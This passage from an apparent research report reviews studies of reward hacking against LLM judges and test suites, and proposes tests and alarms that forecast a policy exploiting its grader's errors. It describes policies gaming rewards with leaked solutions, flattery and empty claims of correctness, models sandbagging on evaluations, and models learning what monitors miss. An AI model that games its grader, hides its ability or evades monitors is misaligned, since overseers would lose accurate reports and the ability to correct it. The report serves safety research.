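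Another candidate measured how well a judge detects a wrong last step, which is the weakness in the example of the school's paper and pens. It did worse than AUC, with a rank correlation of 0.57. All eight candidates measured properties of the judge, and none measured what the policy could predict about it.

### How often the policy already produces the exploit

Lyu and colleagues' exposure score combines how often the policy produces a pattern at the start of training with how often the judge accepts it. They studied 14 families of answers that contain no mathematics, from stray symbols to bare claims of being correct. To measure acceptance, they submitted one example from each family to seven judges on 471 problems.

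One judge accepted each example on at most 0.4% of the problems, while another accepted essentially only one example, but did so on 85% of the problems. The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers did little to predict these differences. The six judges that Lyu and colleagues checked were between 93% and 99% accurate at separating the policy's right answers from its wrong ones. Fine-tuning one of the six had produced another, raising accuracy from 93% to 98%, but the policy exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one.

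The researchers planted each family in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples. They rotated these doses across three versions of the policy so that every family appeared at every dose, regardless of how the judges rated it. This let them compare exposure with each of its two factors.

| Measurement before training | AUC for whether a pattern is exploited | Correctly picks the first exploited pattern |
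|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 | 12 of 12 runs |
| Judge's acceptance of the pattern | 0.937 | 6 of 12 runs |
| Policy's starting frequency | 0.847 | 2 of 12 runs |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | 0.379 | cannot rank patterns |

Acceptance alone predicts *whether* the policy will exploit a pattern nearly as well as exposure does. The starting frequency mainly helps to predict which pattern comes first. The judge's ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance, which seems to conflict with Wang's finding that more accurate judges held up better. But the two studies involve different kinds of error. Wang's policies submitted plausible wrong solutions, and a judge's AUC measures how well it handles those. An empty answer is so unlike ordinary work that a judge's accuracy on ordinary work doesn't predict how it will score one.

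Exposure also forecast when exploitation would begin. In the runs with exploitation, the onset step t and the exposure x, measured in rewarded answers per step, roughly followed ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 ln x. This formula puts the onset near step 138 for an exposure of two and near step 68 for an exposure of four. Doubling the exposure roughly halves the number of steps before onset, as one would expect if a pattern becomes dominant after being rewarded a fixed number of times.

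Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions before ten further runs. In six, they planted only two patterns, so that the one with the higher exposure was weaker on one of the two factors. The policy exploited the higher-exposure pattern first all six times. Exploitation always began within the predicted range, but earlier than its centre. In the other four, they blocked one pattern and predicted which one the policy would exploit instead, and they were right three times.

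The failed prediction shows what exposure leaves out. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary answers, so switching to the pattern gained almost nothing. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, this is the break-even confidence again. A refined score takes it into account:

p(F − q)/√(q(1 − q)),

where p is the pattern's starting frequency, F is the judge's acceptance rate for it and q is the acceptance rate for the starting policy's answers in general. The score is negative whenever a pattern does worse than an ordinary attempt. It raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly because it gave low scores to patterns on easy problems, which the policy never exploited. It too picked the wrong pattern in the run that exposure got wrong.

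This is the strongest forecasting result so far, but it depends on favourable conditions. The researchers had planted the patterns and had a list of them, but a developer can't calculate the exposure of an exploit they haven't listed. The planting was also often heavy, with planted answers making up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs.

### Finding the weak tasks without a list

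Developers can sometimes do without a list by collecting the policy's own mistakes. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) did this for programming problems judged by automated tests. Each problem had about three original tests, and another project had written about a hundred extra ones. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the starting model. A problem's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. If ten programs pass the original tests and four of those fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 40%.

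Zhang then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the original tests as its reward. A problem's leakiness before training closely tracked the share of its rewarded programs that failed the extra tests during training (rank correlation 0.80). Adjusting for the problem's difficulty hardly changed the correlation (0.79). On the 77 problems the audit had marked as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The pattern held for two other model families.

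However, the audit was accurate largely because little changed during training. The share of false positives among rewarded programs didn't grow in any of the three families, and it declined in one. The starting models already made most of the characteristic mistakes that the trained models made. Zhang also trained a second version of each model with the extra tests as its reward. In the main family, this version did only 0.20 percentage points better than the first on new problems, and the data make a gap above 0.75 points unlikely.

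The audit showed where the judge would reward wrong programs, but not whether training would produce more of them. Zhang's explanation is that right and wrong programs earn the same reward if they pass, so when a batch of attempts at one problem contains both, the reward doesn't push the model towards the wrong one. All the rewarded programs were false positives in only 12–14% of the batches that had any rewarded program. Some false positives also weren't real judge errors. When Zhang examined every false positive in the main family, about 48% were actually wrong programs, and many of the others had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests.

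### Predicting when exploitation takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng and colleagues forecast the onset of exploitation, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exhibit reward hacking. Their policies solved programming problems with a known loophole, such as a prompt that let the model write the function that would test its solution.

The starting rate of hacking did not reliably predict onset. One policy that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the halfway point than another that hacked less. The same policy also reached it at very different times when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem or the learning rate. Even runs with identical settings varied. Deng and colleagues therefore predict a distribution of onset steps for a given policy and training recipe.

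Their simulator ignores the network's billions of parameters. For each problem, it tracks three probabilities: that the policy solves it, hacks it or does something else. The researchers estimate the starting values by sampling the untrained policy many times. At each simulated step, the program picks the problems that the recipe prescribes, draws random outcomes from their current probabilities and updates the probabilities for all problems. In simplified form, the update is

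new S ∝ α × old S + β,

where S holds the three probabilities for one problem. The factor α strengthens or weakens an existing tendency, and β can introduce a tendency that was nearly absent. Both depend on the outcomes just drawn, including those on other problems, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely elsewhere. The researchers fit these effects to real training runs, called reference runs, and then simulate a new recipe many times.

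In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a policy with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict eight recipes for a policy with 4 billion. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when five real runs of the target recipe were used to predict the other five. The rank correlation between the predicted and true order of the recipes was 0.85 for the simulator and 0.67 for the real runs. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one recipe, probably because its runs never reached onset and the researchers counted the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average errors are about 13% and 27%.

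Deng and colleagues also used the simulator's forecasts to choose four orderings of the problems. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones.

The simulator's main drawback is that someone has to let exploitation happen first. It needs reference runs on the same set of problems, with the same loophole and a reliable detector of hacking. It can forecast exploitation in the next training run, but not of a loophole that no earlier run has found or that the detector misses. An error-prediction test would have to prove useful in those cases to be worth adding.

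### What error prediction could still add

None of these studies asked a policy to predict its judge's verdicts, so the policy's skill at this hasn't yet been compared with the other measurements. An exploratory follow-up by Zhang comes closest. Two frontier models could only weakly assess their own false positives, and the best reader Zhang tried did far worse on those errors than on a weaker model's. Predicting a judge's error includes recognising that an accepted program is wrong, so a strong policy might predict poorly on its own most convincing mistakes. However, two models on one set of problems are too few to generalise from.

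The existing results give some reason to doubt that error prediction would add much. Exposure forecasts exploitation well without any measure of how well the policy can predict its grader's errors. Deng and colleagues predicted when a larger model would start hacking from its starting behaviour and the training dynamics of a much smaller model. If the larger model had been better at predicting its grader's errors and had started hacking sooner as a result, their forecast should have been less accurate. But the models were small and the exploits were crude, and error prediction seems least likely to matter under those conditions.

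The experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that an exposure score could miss some exploitation. Their model came to exploit five errors without being rewarded for them. The exposure score for these errors would be zero, because the simulated reward model never favoured them. A test of what their model had learned from the documents could have revealed all five.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have scored a model's predictions of its evaluator's errors before training and recorded exploitation after it, but the studies above include most of the parts needed for one.

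Testing whether error prediction forecasts the onset of exploitation would need many more policy–judge pairs than Wang's twelve. About 32 independent pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between error prediction and onset, after adjusting for three other measurements, at the usual 5% significance level. A correlation of 0.3 would need about 88 pairs, and pairs that share a judge or policy count for less than independent ones. Wang's whole study used about 67 GPU-hours for 46 runs, so 88 pairs with three runs each would take roughly 400 GPU-hours. But models that small may all predict their judges at chance level, as most of the small models in Ashley and colleagues' study did when they had no help, and their scores would then not vary enough to forecast onset. With policies of 4 billion parameters, at the 49 hours per run that Deng and colleagues report, the total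 rises to about 13,000 hours.

Before training, the researchers would take four measurements for every pair:

- F, the judge's false-positive rate on the policy's own wrong answers;
- x, the share of the policy's starting answers that are both wrong and accepted;
- G, the capability gap, defined as in Wang's study;
- K, the policy's judge-specific skill, from an error-prediction test on finished answers.

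They would also record the exploitable share, which K doesn't capture, and lock these scores and a written forecast for each pair. Someone who hasn't seen the scores or forecasts would then determine the onset from ground truth that isn't used in the reward. The definition of onset also has to be fixed in advance, because the gap between policies can depend on the threshold. Under Wang's 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 much sooner than the smaller one (90 steps against 192), but they reached 0.3 at about the same time (45 against 49).

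The analysis could use the model

ln t = a + b₁F + b₂ ln x + b₃G + b₄K + error,

where t is the onset step. Some runs will end without any exploitation. For those, the analysis should use only the fact that onset came later than the last step, as Wang did. The researchers would fit the model with and without K on some of the judges and compare the forecasts on the rest. If including K doesn't improve the forecasts for new judges, the test adds nothing to the cheaper measurements, however well K correlates with onset by itself.

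Even a clear improvement could reflect general ability, since models that predict judges well are probably better at many other things. To test for this, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a policy on past verdicts by the judge it will face, and a second copy on equally many verdicts by a different judge. Both copies would learn what verdicts look like, but only the first would learn this judge's mistakes. If the copies still solve the same problems and produce exploits equally often before training against the judge, and the first copy then starts exploiting it earlier, that would be good evidence that knowing the judge's mistakes mattered.

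The most revealing version would give the judge a weakness that the policy almost never triggers by accident. If one answer in 10,000 exploits it, the judge accepts 90% of those, and each training step samples 256 answers, exposure is about 0.02 rewarded exploits per step, or one every 43 steps. A 300-step run would produce about seven at that rate. The patterns that spread rapidly in Lyu and colleagues' main runs had each earned at least 234 rewards first, so exposure would forecast no exploitation in either copy. A forecast that includes K would predict exploitation in the informed copy. If only that copy started to exploit the weakness, error prediction would have given a warning that exposure couldn't.

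If neither copy exploits the evaluator, knowledge of its errors may be useless for finding rare exploits, or these policies may not be inclined to use that knowledge. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would also need to measure both copies' disposition to exploit before training, for example with Højmark and colleagues' comparison of opposite beliefs about the grader.

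## Running the test as an alarm

Until someone runs that experiment, a developer who uses an error-prediction test as an alarm won't know how well it forecasts exploitation. The developer still has to decide when to test, what score should trigger a response and what the response should be.

### When to test

The first test should come before training, because the policy can start learning about the judge from the first training step. The developer then repeats the test at checkpoints and after any change to the judge, such as an edited rubric, because a low score with the old judge is weak evidence about the new one.

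Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first external release, and checks later versions for large gains after each round of post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. That schedule would often be too late for judge errors, because exploitation could begin partway through a round. In Wang's experiments, one policy had reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 by step 19, so a test every 50 steps would have missed the whole rise.

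Frequent tests needn't require many new verdicts. While the judge stays the same, the developer can reuse its stored verdicts on a fixed set of answers and collect only new predictions from the policy. The developer should occasionally add the policy's latest answers, and get verdicts on those, because the policy's mistakes may change.

### Setting the level

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels, so that a model triggers a warning before it could reach a critical level between assessments. If models improve too fast for this safety buffer, the company may test more often or adjust the threshold.

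The same reasoning works for error prediction. Suppose the developer measures precision on the tenth of wrong answers that the model considers most likely to fool the judge. Let B be the break-even confidence, r the fastest rise in precision per step in earlier runs, T the number of steps between tests, D the number of steps that pass while the developer scores the test and decides what to do, and m an allowance for sampling error. The trigger level is then

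L = B − r(T + D) − m.

With Steinhardt's rewards, B is about 91%. If precision rises by at most 3 points per 100 steps, tests run every 100 steps, and a decision takes another 50 steps, precision could rise by 4.5 points before anyone acts, so the alarm level drops to 86.5%. Allowing for sampling error with 190 answers in the measured tenth lowers it by about 4 more points, so the alarm should sound at about 82%. A model with a true precision of 86.5% would trigger it about 95% of the time. Pausing training during scoring makes D zero and allows a slightly higher level.

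An average over a tenth of the answers can hide a smaller group that the model could already exploit. If the judge accepts all of the safest 2% and 70% of the other 8%, precision for the whole tenth is 76%, and the alarm does not go off. The developer should therefore also check smaller groups, although this takes more test items.

The formula is much less useful for judges that only accept or reject. For these, the break-even is the acceptance rate for honest attempts, perhaps 20% on hard problems. Given the other figures, the trigger would be about 11%. A judge that accepts 16% of wrong answers, as one of Wang's did at the start, would set off the alarm even if the model picked answers at random. On such problems, the developer would do better to repair the judge immediately.

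### Who responds, and how

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a response procedure for a different alarm, a monitor of what models do in training and evaluations. When the monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

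An error-prediction alarm is less urgent, because exploitation may not have started, and experts may need days to check the answers. But the developer can use the same default and stop the run at the next checkpoint unless someone shows that the alarm was false. Someone who doesn't depend on the run finishing on time should make that decision.

The first step is to recheck the labels and collect fresh verdicts. If the result holds, the model's predictions show where the judge needs repair. In the earlier example with 400 wrong answers, model A marked 38 of the judge's 100 errors and model B marked 90. A perfect independent check of the marked answers would reduce the judge's false-positive rate from 25% to 15.5% with model A's predictions, and to 2.5% with model B's. Model B is therefore much more useful for finding errors, even though it was less dangerous than model A at a break-even of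 91%.

If the marked errors have a common cause, such as a preference for long answers, changing the judge's instructions may be enough. Otherwise the developer can replace the judge or pause the run. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs.

Any repair to the judge creates a new one, which needs a new test. The developer also shouldn't train the policy to score lower on the test, since that would reward it for hiding the skill.

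Google DeepMind's response plans can include updating the alert threshold if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable after a false alarm, but a developer under time pressure could keep raising the threshold. Before training starts, the developer can write down the conditions for changing it, which makes this harder.

### When most alarms are false

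Suppose that 5% of training runs would end in exploitation, and that the alarm goes off in 80% of those runs and in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 would end in exploitation, and the alarm would go off in 40 of them. It would also go off in 95 of the other 950 runs. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be correct.

Acting on every alarm means responding about 3.4 times for each bad run caught. If the response always works, this policy is worthwhile when the loss from exploitation would be more than 3.4 times the loss from responding. Rechecking a hundred answers will usually meet that condition, but abandoning a month of training may not. If the response prevents exploitation only half the time, the loss from exploitation has to be nearly seven times the loss from responding.

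A second test can help the developer decide when to take disruptive steps. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it will confirm 32 of the 40 real alarms and nine or ten of the 95 false ones, so about 77% of confirmed alarms will be real. It will miss the other eight real alarms. The developer could therefore make easy repairs after every alarm and pause only after a confirmed one. But two tests that use the same items and judge will probably make some of the same mistakes.

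Frequent testing creates more false alarms. With ten independent tests per run, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, the alarm would go off at least once in 65% of runs where nothing is wrong. To keep the rate at 10% per run, each test would need a rate of about 1%. Successive tests of the same model are likely to make similar mistakes, so the real increase would be smaller.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common exploitation is. Exploitation occurred in 12 of Lyu and colleagues' 36 main runs, and at that rate 80% of alarms would be real. Su saw it in one of 16 runs, and at that rate about 35% would be real. Neither study estimates how often exploitation occurs in ordinary training.

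In the invented example, the chance of exploitation falls from 5% to 1.2% if the alarm doesn't go off. But nobody has measured the detection and false-alarm rates of a real error-prediction test, so developers can't yet claim a particular reduction.

### When a silent alarm is misleading

The alarm may stay silent because the developer asked the question badly. The developer can check this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a few of the judge's verdicts. If 50 examples raise its precision from 60% to 85%, the original test probably missed knowledge the model already had, or the judge's errors follow a very simple pattern. Either way, the developer should compare the higher figure with the trigger level.

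A model might also recognise the test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. To check for this, the developer can present the same items as a safety evaluation, as an ordinary forecasting task and as a request to help improve the judge, or vary the stated consequences of a high score. The developer should also reword the prompt without changing its stated purpose or consequences, to measure how much scores vary anyway. If precision stays between 78% and 82% across these rewordings but drops to 65% when the prompt mentions safety, the model's performance depends on the purpose given in the prompt.

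Scores well below chance are another possible sign. When a model has to pick which of two wrong answers the judge accepts, a model that guesses will get 40 or fewer out of 100 right only about 3% of the time. But a model may also score this low because it has a wrong idea of the judge. Some small models in Ashley and colleagues' study did worse than random guessing, and nothing suggested that they were hiding anything. Stable scores don't prove that a model is honest, because a model that recognises the test in every form could do equally badly each time.

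The judge may also have changed since the developer collected its verdicts, perhaps because its provider updated the model. The developer can check for this by rerunning the judge on a control set of, say, 200 stored items. If the judge normally repeats 97% of its verdicts on these items and now repeats only 88%, the developer needs to collect new verdicts for the whole test and redo the break-even calculation.

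If test items and the judge's verdicts on them leak into the policy's training data, the policy may memorise them. Its score would then rise on old items but not on fresh ones of the same kind. Yue and Vance saw a similar effect with a grader whose errors had no pattern.

When the judge's errors do have a pattern, a model can learn it from leaked items and then score higher on fresh items too. The test has then helped create the ability it was meant to detect. Reports about the test carry a similar risk, since Marks and colleagues' model learned of 52 supposed errors from documents alone. Developers should keep some items unused and keep detailed descriptions of a judge's weaknesses out of training data.

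### Why developers rely on imperfect tests

Other capability assessments have many of the same problems. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the science is still developing and that its assessments will often be partly subjective. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several changes in the latest version but objects that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging as a research category and says the company was still developing threat models and evaluations for it. Because a model may sandbag, a developer who sets a precise trigger of 82% may still not know whether the measured score was the model's best.

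Developers can reply that they don't depend on a single score. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds may also draw on expert assessments and other information. The company tries to give models suitable tools and enough computation in its evaluations to approximate the systems people will build with them. The safety buffer allows for some remaining underestimation.

A buffer works well against weak elicitation, as long as the skill it misses is smaller than the buffer. It works much less well against sandbagging, because a model that can hide some of its skill might hide more than any buffer allows for. Relying on a low score therefore requires separate evidence that the model tried.

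Monitoring a model's behaviour instead of testing its ability has drawbacks too. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the model activity it covers, though this varies a lot between tasks. And a monitor can detect exploitation only after the model has started to attempt it.

### Alarms that work during training

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, look for exploitation in the policy's answers. Their Evaluator Stress Test makes five versions of an answer with a different format but the same content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. It makes another five by paraphrasing the content or extracting its main points while keeping the format. If Δ_fmt and Δ_cnt are the average drops in the judge's score after these two kinds of change, the test calculates

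G = Δ_fmt/(Δ_fmt + Δ_cnt + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high G means that the score depends more on format than on content. The full system also tracks how well the judge's scores correlate with human ratings, and looks for right answers with invalid reasoning.

The researchers tried the test on four language tasks with two sizes of Llama 3 model, two training methods and two judges. They report a precision of 74.2%, a recall (the share of real cases caught) of 78.6% and a false-positive rate of 6.2%. The precision and recall look slightly too high as overall figures, because they match the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. Elsewhere the paper gives 71.7% and 75.2% for the full system.

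About 17% of the answers in the study were exploitative. If only 5% were, about 40% of alarms would be real at the same recall and false-positive rate. When the researchers used only the rewrites they were most confident had preserved the meaning, the false-positive rate fell to 3.1% and recall to 71.3%. At a 5% base rate, about 55% of alarms would then be real, but the system would miss more exploitative answers.

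Akter and colleagues also report that, in runs of ten checkpoints, the alarm sounded a median of three checkpoints before human raters noticed a decline in quality. This figure doesn't measure warning before exploitation begins. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation with human ratings had already fallen by 0.15 when the alarm sounded at checkpoint 4. With the Llama judge, the alarm sounded at checkpoint 3. The paper's protocol allows no alarms during the first five checkpoints, which are reserved for calibration, so a developer who followed it would have lost two or three checkpoints of warning.

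The format test is weak against exploits that don't depend on format. By itself, it caught only 11.7% to 18.3% of cases involving confident falsehoods, flattering agreement or invented citations. Adding the other detectors raised this to between 70.8% and 74.6%, mainly because tracking the correlation with human ratings caught most of these cases. An error-prediction test could check for these exploits before training if it includes answers of those kinds.

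When Akter and colleagues used the alarm to trigger format penalties, changes of judge or data filtering, people preferred the policy's answers in 60.4% of comparisons, up from 52.1%. The method added about 2% to the computation. The results apply only to judges that stay fixed during training. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, an earlier paper by the same team (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), warns that changing conditions, false alarms and adaptation by the policy make such countermeasures harder to use in practice.

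### Searching for exploits in advance

A developer can also have another model search for exploits before training starts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the electronics company Xiaomi did this for two large models. In early experiments, the models had passed coding tests by finding published solutions instead of solving the problems. The team removed files that revealed solutions, deleted later versions of the code and restricted network access. A "hack agent" then looked for remaining weaknesses. It found many exploits that the team hadn't seen in training, and each round of repairs exposed more. The team continued until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

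Xiaomi kept auditing during training because the policy might discover shortcuts that the hack agent had missed. For many of the coding tasks, a grader set the reward to zero when it confirmed that an answer relied on a leaked solution. The company reports that confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task) throughout training for both models. That figure leaves out any exploits that the audits and the grader failed to recognise. Each training step had about 25,000 trajectories, so 2% would be about 500 per step.

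An exploit that a hack agent has carried out is stronger evidence of a weakness than a predicted judge error. But if the agent finds no exploit, one may still exist, and most of Xiaomi's examples involve leaked solutions rather than wrong answers that a judge misreads. In another Xiaomi check, which is closer to an error-prediction test, a coding agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent flagged solutions that passed the tests but seemed wrong. Solutions of this kind that experts have confirmed would make good items for an error-prediction test.

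*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains the searcher and the detector together. A "Hacker" model learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection by an "Auditor". The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability A that an answer is genuine. In the main training run, the policy's reward is R × A^γ, where R is the reward model's score and γ controls how strongly a low A reduces the reward.

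In one model, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of flattering agreement from 34.1% to 67.6%, but with the Auditor the rate rose only to 36.4%. The Auditor's AUC averaged 0.82 across flattery, excessive length and cheating on code tests. The paper also reports false-positive rates of 4.4–6.8% and miss rates of 5.2–8.6%. Those rates imply an AUC of at least 0.85, so they presumably come from an easier set of answers.

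An Auditor trained on flattery also worked fairly well on excessive length, and one trained on excessive length worked fairly well on flattery, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from cheating on code was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62. A developer therefore can't assume that an alarm tested on one kind of exploit will work for another. True performance diverged from reward early and abruptly in coding, but only after long training for flattery, so a test schedule that suits one task may be too slow for another.

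Both methods could complement an error-prediction test. The Hacker gets many attempts to learn the reward model's weaknesses, and could find some that the untrained policy can't predict. The test would then show which of the Hacker's discoveries the policy can already predict. Once the Auditor affects the reward, the test should treat it as part of the judge. Beigi and colleagues assume the reward model stays fixed, so changing it would probably require a new Auditor too.

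### Thresholds in safety frameworks

No developer's or regulator's framework in 2026 appears to set a threshold for a model's ability to predict its evaluator's errors. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of twelve developers, reports that most of the policies describe dangerous capability levels and compare them with test results. The levels closest to error prediction concern manipulation and the ability to avoid oversight.

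Google DeepMind has an exploratory level for "harmful manipulation", which applies to models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, causing severe harm. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company's tests for this include human participants. A model far below this level could still predict which sums a reward model fails to check. A model could also be very persuasive without being able to predict which of its arguments will work.

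OpenAI handles persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks. The framework's first version had a critical level for models that could convince almost anyone, and the blogger Zvi criticised the removal of that level in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The updated framework lists "Undermining Safeguards" and sandbagging as research categories, which don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment.

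In response to legal requirements, OpenAI produced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shows how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers some internal uses of models where the risk comes from models circumventing oversight. However, circumventing oversight is a behavior, and predicting a judge's errors is at most one of the abilities a model would need for it.

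Google DeepMind's level for stealth and situational awareness comes closest. A model reaches this level when it is good enough at finding and using relevant details of its setting, and at getting around basic oversight, that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Knowing which actions a monitor will miss is part of that ability, so an error-prediction test with the monitor as the judge could serve as one of the company's early-warning evaluations. The company would still have to choose a trigger score, because the framework defines this level only in words.
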